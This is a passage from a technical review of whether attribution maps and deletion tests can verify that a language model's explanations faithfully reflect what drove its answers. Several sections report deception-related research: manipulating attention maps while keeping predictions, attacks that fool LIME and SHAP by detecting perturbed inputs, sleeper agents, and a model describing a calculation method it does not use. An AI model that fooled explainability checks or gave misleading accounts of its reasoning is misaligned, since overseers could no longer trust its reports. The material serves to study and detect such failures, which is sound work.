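| At least two of five independent methods report it | 60% |

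The last row describes someone who tries five methods and publishes only those that show agreement. At least two of the five will show agreement 99% of the time if reliance is shared, but also 66% of the time if it is not. Two published methods that show agreement are therefore weaker evidence than a single verdict from a method chosen in advance. Investigators can avoid this problem by reporting every method they ran.

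Investigators can estimate the figure of 0.4 by running both methods on control pairs, such as an answer and an unrelated text, and counting how often each method reports agreement. If each reports agreement for 40% of the pairs, independent methods should both report it for about 16%, while fully dependent methods will both report it for 40%. The figure of 0.8 is harder to estimate because it requires pairs of outputs known to share their evidence.

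The way the methods work gives some idea of how dependent they are likely to be.

| Methods | Pass gradients or credit back through the network | Run the model on altered inputs | Need a baseline or replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | yes | no | no |
| SmoothGrad | yes | noisy copies | no |
| Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP | yes | points between baseline and input | yes |
| DeepLIFT, Deep-SHAP | yes | the baseline | yes |
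| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | no | copies with features missing | yes |

Methods from the same row are poor checks on each other. Jukić and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave identical rankings on their BiLSTM for all four datasets, so the second method added no independent evidence. They still counted the pair as perfect agreement in their averages. Their average tau for four methods was 0.52 on the sentences labelled for subjectivity, but it would have been 0.45 without Deep-SHAP.

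Methods from different rows can still share a setting. Neely and colleagues used the padding token as the baseline for every method that needed one, so if the model responded oddly to padding, several maps could have been affected in the same way. Integrated Gradients with a zero-embedding baseline and LIME with deleted words would be a more independent pair. But these two still explain the same target and score the same tokens, so a start marker that affects every output could raise their agreement.

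It also matters how specific the agreement is. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. They computed maps with Integrated Gradients and, as a check, with Partition SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by masking groups of tokens. Both methods highlighted words for things in the picture, such as "reach" and "cookies", and conversational words such as "well". But for the 20 words with the most extreme Integrated Gradients scores, the methods agreed on whether the word counted for or against dementia in only 11 cases, compared with the 10 expected from guessing.

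The Integrated Gradients maps also did badly in deletion tests. Masking the top 5% of the words that supposedly supported a dementia prediction lowered its probability by only 0.008. Restoring the top half after masking it lowered the probability by 0.09 instead of raising it. The two methods had highlighted the same kinds of words, but this did not make the scores for individual words reliable. Transcripts of people describing one picture are full of such words, so two maps could easily both highlight them and have little else in common.

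### Averaging several maps into one

Some researchers combine the maps instead of comparing them. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) makes the case by analogy with prediction, where averaging several models often beats using one. Suppose that $m$ methods all estimate the same scores, that each has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average map's error is

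$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

If the errors in five attribution maps are independent, averaging the maps cuts the error variance by 80%. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts the variance by only 16%, and adding more methods with the same correlation cannot raise that reduction above 20%.

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) reports a test of combinations of two to seven attribution methods on 100 images. As more methods were combined, robustness and faithfulness scores improved at first and then levelled off. Perturbation-based methods such as LIME were more robust than gradient-based ones, but combining the two kinds did better still. The weights used to combine the methods were optimised for robustness or faithfulness, so some improvement on such scores was to be expected.

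Plain averages seem to do less well. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) finds that an aggregate's robustness behaves like an average of its members' robustness and stays within their range. The 2019 paper found aggregates much more robust than single methods, but it tested them against deliberate attacks. An attack on one method may leave the others unaffected, and averaging then reduces the attack's effect.

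*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) converts each method's scores to ranks and averages the ranks, giving more weight to methods that agree more with the others. The paper tests the combined ranks by using them to weight the features of a separate five-nearest-neighbour classifier and measuring how well that classifier performs. When feature importance was summarised across a whole dataset, weighting by agreement was no better than a plain average. For individual predictions, it matched or beat the plain average on seven of eight datasets. These results show that the weights help another classifier to predict, but they don't show what the original model relied on. Weighting by agreement also favours near-duplicate methods. If a set contains Integrated Gradients, Grad-SHAP and LIME, the first two will raise each other's weight even if LIME is closer to the truth.

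Averaging also hides conflicts. The two maps of a loan decision discussed earlier scored income, debt, age and savings as (5, −3, 2, 1) and (−6, −2, 3, 1). Their average is (−0.5, −2.5, 2.5, 1). Income had the largest score in magnitude in both maps but has the smallest in the average, because the two methods disagreed about its sign. Averaging the ranks by magnitude would keep income in first place but still hide the disagreement about its sign.

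The same thing happens when researchers average maps before comparing two outputs. In the earlier example, Integrated Gradients favoured explanation $E$, while the gradient favoured $E'$.

| Map used | Cosine of A and E | Cosine of A and E′ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 1 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The two methods gave opposite results, and the averaged maps suggest a clear preference for $E$ only because Integrated Gradients gave larger scores. The third row doesn't show either fact. For claims about shared reliance, it is better to report each method's result separately.

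### Training a model so that methods concur

Developers can also raise cross-method agreement by changing the model. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small neural networks on three tables of data with a loss of the form

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda D ,$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ penalises wrong predictions and $D$ penalises disagreement between the gradient's map and the Integrated Gradients map. They measured this disagreement with a mixture of Pearson's and Spearman's correlation. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement.

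On housing data, with $\lambda = 0.5$, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods used in training rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. Unrelated rankings would agree on half of the pairs, so SmoothGrad and LIME moved from near chance to substantial agreement. On electricity data, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and all the trained networks stayed more accurate than a linear model.

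Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the networks had just learned to produce uninformative maps. They added random features with no predictive value to the data and counted how often one of them appeared among the five highest-scoring features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with training for agreement. Random maps would include one more than 98% of the time, so the networks' maps evidently still distinguished useful features from useless ones.

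Training for agreement also made the networks closer to linear. But when the researchers made networks more linear with weight decay instead, agreement hardly improved. One possible reason is that the gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank features differently even in a linear model. For $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (4, 1) with a zero baseline, the gradient gives (1, 2) and Integrated Gradients gives (4, 2).

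Jukić and colleagues raised agreement without training for it directly. One of their techniques penalises a text classifier when its internal state for a word moves far from that word's embedding. For DistilBERT on the subjectivity data, this raised the average tau from 0.18 to 0.36, and most of their models stayed about as accurate as before. They take this as a sign that attribution methods disagree partly because the internal states mix information from different words. The maps also agreed less on easy-to-learn examples than on ambiguous ones.

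A model trained in these ways may be easier to explain, but a second method's agreement adds little evidence, because the training has made the methods likely to agree whatever the model relies on. In the earlier example, this puts the investigator closer to 67% than to 80%. The maps also describe the retrained model, so they are not evidence about the original one. The same caution applies when training rewards similar maps for an answer and its explanation.

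### Changing the map but not the prediction

Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that a developer can move a model's attention maps a long way while its predictions barely change. Unlike Jain and Wallace, they trained a complete new model, minimising

$$\text{change in prediction} - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{old}}),$$

where the second term rewards attention weights that differ from the original model's. They measured the distance between maps with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical maps to about 0.69 for maps that put their weight on entirely different words. The arrows in the table run from a copy that only imitates the original predictions ($\lambda = 0$) to the most accurate model whose maps moved by at least 0.4. The last column gives the F1 of the original model and of that manipulated model.

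| Task | Change in prediction | Distance between maps | F1, original and manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.012 → 0.015 | 0.10 → 0.41 | 0.775, 0.775 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.008 → 0.017 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.938, 0.942 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.032 → 0.036 | 0.08 → 0.51 | 0.831, 0.823 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.011 → 0.014 | 0.04 → 0.41 | 0.902, 0.906 |

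The original and manipulated models make nearly the same predictions, but Wiegreffe and Pinter found a test that usually exposed the manipulation. They gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word separately and trained it to make the same classifications. With the original weights, it reached an F1 of 0.824 on SST and 0.905 on IMDb. With weights from manipulated models, it reached only 0.592 and 0.700, worse than with equal weights for every word. On the anaemia task, however, the manipulated weights worked as well as the originals.

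Comparing attention with another attribution method might also expose such a model, unless the developer had manipulated both maps. A single attack can work on more than one method. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, in which the model relied on a single feature and the attackers counted how often the methods ranked an unused feature first. A model that detects the incomplete inputs used by LIME and KernelSHAP, and responds to them differently, could make both maps agree on the wrong feature. The plain gradient uses only the real input, so it would be a better check on this attack than another method that removes features.

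## If two maps match, do the two outputs use the input in the same way?

Two outputs can have identical attribution maps and still respond differently when someone removes a word. Take an input of (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0), and these targets for an answer and its explanation:

$$A = x_1 x_2, \qquad E = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2 .$$

If each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), $A$ is high only when both are present, and $E$ is high when at least one is.

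| Features present | $A$ | $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

For the Shapley value, $x_1$ contributes 0 to $A$ when it is added first and 1 when it is added second. For $E$ it contributes 1 and then 0, so its average is 0.5 for both outputs. Integrated Gradients gives the same result. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha$ for $A$ and $1-\alpha$ for $E$, and both average 0.5. Each formula treats the two features alike, so both methods give both outputs the map (0.5, 0.5), and the cosine between the maps is 1. Yet removing $x_1$ alone takes $A$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $E$ at 1.

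If $x_1$ is "friends" and $x_2$ is "people", the model needs both words to answer "have fun", but either word is enough to produce the explanation. Both outputs rely equally on "friends" in the sense that the word gets the same share of credit for each, but removing only that word would stop the model from giving the answer and not from producing the explanation.

The same map fits many other functions. Let $t$ be the output when only one of the features is present:

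$$f_t(x_1,x_2) = t\,(x_1+x_2) + (1-2t)\,x_1x_2 .$$

Setting $t=0$ gives $A$ and $t=1$ gives $E$, and both methods assign (0.5, 0.5) for every value of $t$. With $t = 1.5$, removing $x_1$ raises the output from 1 to 1.5, although $x_1$ has a positive score. An output of 1.5 is possible if the output is a logit, but not if it is a probability.

Occlusion and the gradient do separate $A$ from $E$, giving (1, 1) for $A$ and (0, 0) for $E$, but they fail on other pairs. Suppose one output needs at least two of three features and another needs at least one. With all three present, removing any single feature changes neither output, so occlusion gives (0, 0, 0) for both, even though removing two features lowers only the first output. A map of $n$ features has $n$ numbers, while the model can respond differently to each of the $2^n$ combinations of features, so the maps cannot show every difference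 between outputs.

### What complete and linear maps cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). They treat reading a map as a hypothesis test in which an investigator sees an unknown model's map at one input and must decide whether the model has some behaviour, such as producing a higher output when feature $j$ increases slightly.

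Let $H_1$ be the set of possible models that have the behaviour and $H_0$ the set of those that lack it. The test's sensitivity is its probability of a correct verdict on the least favourable model in $H_1$, and its specificity is the same for $H_0$. Always reporting the behaviour gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and tossing a coin gives ½ for each. Both strategies score a total of 1. The theorem says that, under its conditions, no test based on the map can do better:

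$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

One condition is that the attribution method is complete, meaning that the attributions sum to the model's output minus a baseline value. For SHAP, the baseline value is the model's average output over a reference distribution. The other condition is that the method is linear, meaning that the map of a sum of functions is the sum of their maps. If a model adds up separate functions of its features, the method then credits each feature with its own function's contribution. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

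The third condition is that the set of possible models is moderately rich. Roughly, this means we can change a model's values far from the input without changing its behaviour nearby. Neural networks easily satisfy this, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

Three functions of a single feature show why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Straight lines connect each function's values and continue beyond 2.

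| Output at 0, 1 and 2 | Score at 2 | Effect of a slight increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | output rises |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 | output falls |
| 3, 0, 1 | −2 | output rises |

Every complete method gives these scores, because with one feature the score must equal the whole change from the baseline. Given a score of 1, a test reports "rises" with some probability $p$, so it is right about the first function with probability $p$ and about the second with probability $1-p$, which add up to 1. Conversely, the third function behaves exactly like the first near the input but has a score of the opposite sign. Linearity extends the argument to larger models, because adding a function of the other features to any of these functions doesn't change the feature's score.

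Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns methods that have both completeness and linearity. The two properties are compatible, though later papers sometimes describe the theorem as a conflict between them. The result of Caraker and colleagues is a conflict between properties, but it concerns rankings of correlated features. A method that lacks either completeness or linearity falls outside Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, but this doesn't make its maps more revealing. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. Occlusion also has linearity without completeness, and it could not distinguish the two outputs with three features.

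The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show whether maps of ordinary trained networks mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on practical tasks such as finding spurious features and algorithmic recourse (finding a change to the input that would produce a better decision). Common attribution methods often did little better than random guessing.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also provides some evidence from inside language models. In a sentiment classification task, SHAP scores for features from a sparse autoencoder failed to predict the direction in which changing a feature would move the output. The study used few features and could have missed a modest relationship, so it illustrates the problem more than it estimates how often the problem occurs.

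Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating which behaviour matters and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, an investigator can test whether small increases in a feature tend to raise the output by trying many of them and counting how often it rises. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 random increases are enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, far more than the 500 altered copies behind each LIME map in the PSCB. Simple questions need fewer queries. For $A$ and $E$, evaluating each output once without $x_1$ is enough to reveal the difference.

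### From one output to two

The theorem's basic form covers one output of an unknown model, and an extension in the paper's appendix covers models with several outputs. If further conditions hold, the extension suggests a limit on using maps to check self-consistency. Even if an answer and its explanation have identical maps, the maps may not show whether both outputs respond in the same way to a change in the prompt.

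- The investigator must compute both maps exactly, with one complete and linear method, over the same features and with the same baseline. For generated text, this means rescoring fixed texts and holding the answer fixed in the explanation's prompt.
- The behaviour in question must be one that the maps leave open, such as the effect of removing one word. Complete maps do determine the total change from the baseline to the input.
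- The two outputs must be able to vary separately. Among the models the investigator considers possible, some must produce this pair of maps with matching responses, and others must produce it with different responses.

The last requirement is the least certain for language models. The same weights produce the answer and the explanation, and training might tie the two outputs together closely enough to rule out most pairs like $A$ and $E$. If an investigator could demonstrate such a tie, matching maps would be stronger evidence that the two outputs use the input in the same way. Without that demonstration, the match is no reason to favour shared use over a coincidence of scores, and any such reason has to come from what the investigator already knew about the model.

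### When a map does narrow the possibilities

Knowledge about the model can make a map much more useful. If both outputs in the opening example had to be linear, only $t = 0.5$ would fit the map (0.5, 0.5), so the outputs would be the same function.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how strong such knowledge has to be. They start with a class of functions that the model might be. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contain those that give the observed output at the input, and let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contain those that also have the observed map. They call the map informative if

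$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}),$$

where $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels on $n$ data points. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough, because the remaining ones may still be able to do almost anything.

By this standard, the gradient is uninformative when we know only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth. Even a nearly linear model can have an uninformative gradient. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its gradient ranges from −9 to 11.

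The gradient becomes informative when gradients and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. For one feature, suppose the slope at the input $x_0$ is $s$ and changes at a rate of at most $K$. Then for a step of size $h$,

$$\left| f(x_0+h) - f(x_0) - s h \right| \le \tfrac{1}{2} K h^2 .$$

A positive slope therefore guarantees a higher output for any increase smaller than $2s/K$. With $s=1$, the guarantee covers increases below 20 if $K = 0.1$, but only those below 0.02 if $K = 100$.

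Günther and colleagues suggest that a developer could report an explanation together with evidence that it holds throughout a region around the input. An investigator comparing a model's answer with the model's own explanation would need such evidence for the attribution maps of both outputs. Their proofs are for tabular data, however, and deleting a word from a prompt is a large change compared with the neighbourhoods they consider.

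### Does a faithful explanation need a matching map?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that for an explanation to be faithful, the input must contribute similarly to the model's answer and to its explanation, but that this similarity is not sufficient. Without it, they point out, arbitrary parts of the input could influence the explanation. The model would then produce its explanation and its answer by different processes, and the explanation could hide what drove the answer.

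The trouble is that the words an explanation depends on are not the same as the reasons it gives. Suppose that a model rejects a loan application because of a bankruptcy. An honest explanation might be that the applicant's income of $80,000 would normally be enough, but the bankruptcy led to the rejection. To write this, the model has to copy the income from the application, even though it hardly affected the decision. A misleading explanation might be that the bankruptcy record lacked a date, so the application was incomplete. In invented numbers, the maps could look like this:

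| Output | Bankruptcy | Income | Age | Cosine with the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Misleading explanation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

The honest explanation gets the lower score because it gives the applicant more information. Its contrast with the income is useful and accurate, so removing it to improve the match would make the explanation worse.

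A necessary condition is useful only if investigators know when an explanation has failed it. Parcalabescu and Frank do not propose a threshold, so a defender of necessity could reply that 0.78 is similar enough. They concede that even someone who could examine a model's parameters would not know how much the parameters used for the answer and those used for the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

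A mismatch is still suspicious if the bankruptcy strongly affected the decision but the explanation would have been the same without it. In that case, the explanation probably doesn't describe the bankruptcy's role, though the investigator also has to rule out that the relevant information came through the decision, which is in the explanation's prompt. A mismatch where a word affects only the explanation is often harmless, but a symmetric measure such as cosine similarity penalises both kinds.

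A more direct requirement is that an explanation should state reasons that influenced the answer. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model receives several pieces of outside information with a question and ends its response by listing the ones it relied on. Leaving out a piece that influenced the answer is an omission error, and listing one that had no influence is a false attribution. By the same standard, the honest loan explanation passes because it cites the bankruptcy as the cause and does not cite the income.

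*NeuroFaith* (2025) applies a related idea to concepts inside the model. If an explanation mentions concepts $c_1, \dots, c_p$, and $I(c_i)$ is the importance of concept $c_i$ to the model's internal processing, its score is the share of concepts with positive importance:

$$F = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\,[\,I(c_i) > 0\,] .$$

An explanation that names three concepts, two of which matter, scores 2/3. An explanation that names only one minor concept scores 1 even if it leaves out the main cause, so the measure detects false attributions but not omissions. Both approaches compare the explanation's content with what influenced the answer, so they do not need a map of the explanation, and words needed only to write a good sentence do not count against it.

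### Can a misleading explanation match?

There is a stronger case that matching maps are not enough to show that two outputs use the input in the same way. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that consistent outputs could hide very different internal processes, and that the pathways behind an answer and its explanation might not share parameters. They mention "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger reveals a hidden behaviour. They also treat any favourable verdict on a single explanation as provisional, because investigators may not have found the input that exposes an inconsistency. For example, researchers took some time to notice that systems trained on tasks like E-SNLI could often choose the correct label without seeing the first sentence.

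A simpler limitation is that attribution maps do not show how the highlighted words are related. In Admoni and colleagues' example about wind filling sails, the words "sails" and "windy" drove the model's answer. An explanation that wind keeps sails from filling could depend on the same two words to the same degree. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, points out a similar ambiguity in maps that highlight the T-wave, one of the waves in each heartbeat. Such a map could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, a measure of timing.

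An explanation can use the right inputs and still describe the wrong process. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers and found that it uses parallel paths, one to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it adds, though, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying digits. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* attributes the mismatch to training, because the model learned its explanations from human texts but developed its own way of calculating.

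For 47 + 38, the model's calculation and the schoolbook explanation both depend on the digits 4, 7, 3 and 8, so their maps could match closely. Other models also depart from the schoolbook method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a generalised helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. A map of the digits would not distinguish between these procedures.

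Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether faithfulness measures, including CC-SHAP, can detect when an explanation gives the right answer but a false reason for it. They changed the facts a model treated as true, mainly by adding new ones to its context, so that two versions of the model would give the same answer for different reasons. One question was how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The usual answer is two. If the new facts are that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture, the answer is still two, but the reason is different.

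For each version, the researchers paired a faithful explanation, which fitted that version's edited facts, with one that fitted the other version's. They then counted how often each measure scored the faithful explanation higher, which would happen half the time by guessing. The table shows the results for CC-SHAP with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Qwen, post hoc | Gemma, post hoc | Qwen, chain of thought | Gemma, chain of thought |
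|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Completing an analogy | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| Counting objects | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

The extreme results for analogies are hard to interpret because the edits often failed. The edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs, so the labels may be wrong. On the other tasks, CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher in 47% to 60% of pairs. The object-counting task had 1,000 questions, so guessing would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Qwen's post-hoc result of 55.1% is therefore probably better than chance, but far too weak to show that an individual explanation is faithful.

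Zaman and Srivastava used mostly synthetic explanations so that they would reflect the edits. Explanations that Qwen generated itself usually led to lower scores, partly because they often did not mention the edited facts. Editing Qwen's weights instead of its context gave similar CC-SHAP results for fact-checking (0.541) and counting (0.580), so the weak performance does not seem to depend on placing the new facts in the context.

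Noise in the Shapley estimates could explain some of the failures, but the design also creates pairs that would be hard to tell apart from a map of the question. For "Is Rihanna a singer?", one edited model answers "No" because it treats her as a researcher, and the other because it treats her as a lawyer. Both answers are likely to depend on "Rihanna" and "singer". The occupation that distinguishes them is not in the question, so even exact scores for the question's words could leave the false reason undetected.

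## How can shared reliance be tested by changing the input?

If an answer and its explanation depend on the same words, removing those words should make both less likely. An investigator can mask the words that rank highest in the answer's map and check whether the explanation becomes less likely, then mask the words that rank highest in the explanation's map and check the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues' token swap worked this way but required training new models. The version below needs only the original model's log-probabilities. Its evidence comes from the model's responses, as with the repeated queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

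### A cross-output deletion test

1. Record the model's answer $A$ and explanation $E$ for a prompt $x$, and compute a map of each with the same attribution method.
2. Mask the set $S$ of the $k$ tokens that rank highest in the answer's map. Leave the explanation's text unchanged and measure how far its log-probability falls:

$$D_E(S) = \log P(E \mid x) - \log P(E \mid x_{-S}) .$$

3. Compute the same fall for many random sets of $k$ tokens.
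4. Swap the roles. Mask the explanation's top $k$ tokens, measure the fall in the answer's log-probability, and compare it with random masking.
5. Repeat the test with several values of $k$.

In an invented example, masking one word of the hamburger question lowers the two log-probabilities by these amounts:

| | eating | hamburger | friends | people | trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
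| Explanation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Suppose the maps rank the words in the same order as these numbers, and masking two words together causes a fall equal to the sum of their separate falls.

| Words masked | Output rescored | Fall | Average fall, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer's top word (friends) | explanation | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Explanation's top word (trying) | answer | 0.3 | 0.5 |
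| Answer's top two (friends, hamburger) | explanation | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Explanation's top two (trying, friends) | answer | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With one word masked, the answer's top word matters more than average to the explanation, but the explanation's top word matters less than average to the answer. With two words masked, both results reverse. "Friends" is the only word that matters a lot to both outputs, and which comparisons include it depends on $k$, the number of words masked. An investigator who reported only one row could claim either success or failure, depending on the row.

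Masking a small set of features can also reveal differences that masking a larger set would miss. In the earlier example, masking one feature distinguishes the outputs $x_1x_2$ and $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, but masking both does not.

A small fall in the explanation's log-probability can understate its reliance on "friends" in the question. Once the explanation has mentioned "friends", its own text makes the later words likely, so masking the word in the question mainly affects the first mention. A large fall may not be specific to the answer, because "friends" might matter to any text about this question. Rescoring an explanation of "indigestion" with the same words masked would test this.

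The scores from deleting single words are also occlusion maps, so a deletion test still depends on the choice of attribution method. Its advantage is that each score is an effect the investigator has observed, but that effect depends on what replaces the deleted words.

### The choice of replacement text

Walker and Ewetz, for example, replaced whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens in their deletion tests. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how much the removal method matters. They kept the 20% of tokens that a map ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. They then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens. The map's win rate is the share of random sets that preserved less of the original prediction than the map's tokens did.

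In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a probability of 0.78 of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which preserves

$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50} \approx 79\%$$

of the signal and beats 46 of the 50 random sets. When other words fill the gaps, the probability is 0.61. The same two words then preserve 39% of the signal, and their win rate drops from 92% to 68%.

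Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. For attention maps, changing the replacement moved the win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on E-SNLI, where attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with substitute words. The gradient's win rate hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%, so the replacement also determined which method looked better. For Qwen on the same task, attention had a win rate of about 77% with both replacements, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on one way of changing the input.

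The random sets revealed failures that raw scores would have hidden. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method did worse than random. Most of these involved gradient maps that gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In a separate comparison on written reasoning steps from ten frontier models, raw deletion scores and win rates disagreed in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, the raw score looked good but the win rate did not, because removing almost anything harmed the output.

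### Inputs unlike the training data

A model may have seen few texts with gaps in them, so its response to a masked prompt can reflect confusion as well as lost information. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed the nouns from test questions about whether one sentence implies another. Muse Glimmer 30B then gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items on three datasets, and Qwen3.8-27B did so for 90% of the items on one of them. With the nouns in place, the most common answer accounted for 51–64%. Correcting for this preference recovered up to 10 percentage points of accuracy, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a shift towards one answer.

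Such a shift can distort a deletion test. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), completely hiding a film review changed the predicted sentiment only half the time. Gemma-2B called every hidden review negative. With such a model, masking the decisive words of a negative review may not change the answer, and damaging unimportant parts of a positive review may flip it.

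Removing a single word can greatly change a model's accuracy. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found tokens that a person would not need to solve the problem but whose removal made a model's accuracy collapse completely. For another query that the model usually got wrong, removing any one of many tokens raised accuracy to nearly 100%. These effects are real, but they don't show that the model used the tokens as evidence for its answer. Comparing the top-ranked words with random words of a similar kind, and trying several replacements, helps distinguish use as evidence from other effects of changing the input.

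### Removing words and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. As in Wiegreffe and colleagues' masking check, the researcher trains a new model on data without the top-ranked features and measures how far accuracy falls. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) explains that this fall should reflect missing information because the new model was trained on inputs with gaps.

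However, the new model may rely on different evidence from the original. Suppose that "friends" and "people" always occur together in the training data, and that the original model uses only "friends". A new model trained without "friends" can learn to use "people" and be just as accurate. ROAR would then rate "friends" as unimportant, although the original model depended on it entirely. This result describes the information available in the data, but a claim about a model's honesty concerns the model that gave the answer.

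According to the same account, later work on a method called ROAD showed that a retrained model can also infer the correct class from the shape of the mask. For instance, if masking based on a map tends to remove the last words of positive reviews and the first words of negative ones, the retrained model can infer the sentiment from the position of the gaps. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated content and avoids retraining. Another method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model on masked inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests how the model would behave if it could handle such inputs, which may differ from how the deployed model behaves.

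### Faithfulness metrics also disagree

Researchers use deletion tests to decide which map is most faithful, but the tests can conflict. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on one synthetic and four public datasets of tabular data. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network. They computed maps with Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP and KernelSHAP, each with four baselines, and repeated every combination three times. They also added three sets of random maps, for a total of 39 sets for each neural network. The logistic regressions had three more, taken from the true contribution of each feature.

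Barr and colleagues checked the metrics by gradually shuffling the true maps for the synthetic data among the examples. A sound metric should give a steadily worse score as more maps end up with the wrong example.

| Metric | What it measures | Result of the shuffling test |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap (PGI) | average change in the prediction after random changes to the top $k$ features | no steady decline |
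| Ablation | loss of performance as features are disturbed in order of importance | steady decline |
| Bottleneck distance | similarity between one set of maps and the other sets, based on their overall shape | almost no change until more than half were shuffled |

Barr and colleagues found little consensus in how the metrics ranked the sets of maps across the public and synthetic datasets. But the disagreement is narrower in their list of the three best combinations of method and baseline for each neural network. PGI and ablation gave the same three in the same order on all five datasets, and only bottleneck distance differed. Bottleneck distance measures resemblance to other maps, so it would rank a bad map highly if most of the candidates were bad. Part of the reported disagreement therefore comes from treating a measure of similarity as a measure of faithfulness.

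PGI's rankings could also change with its settings. In a dataset of emails with 57 features, the best baseline for Integrated Gradients changed at $k = 12$ and again after $k = 41$. With one kind of random change to the input, PGI ranked random maps above Integrated Gradients with a baseline of median values.

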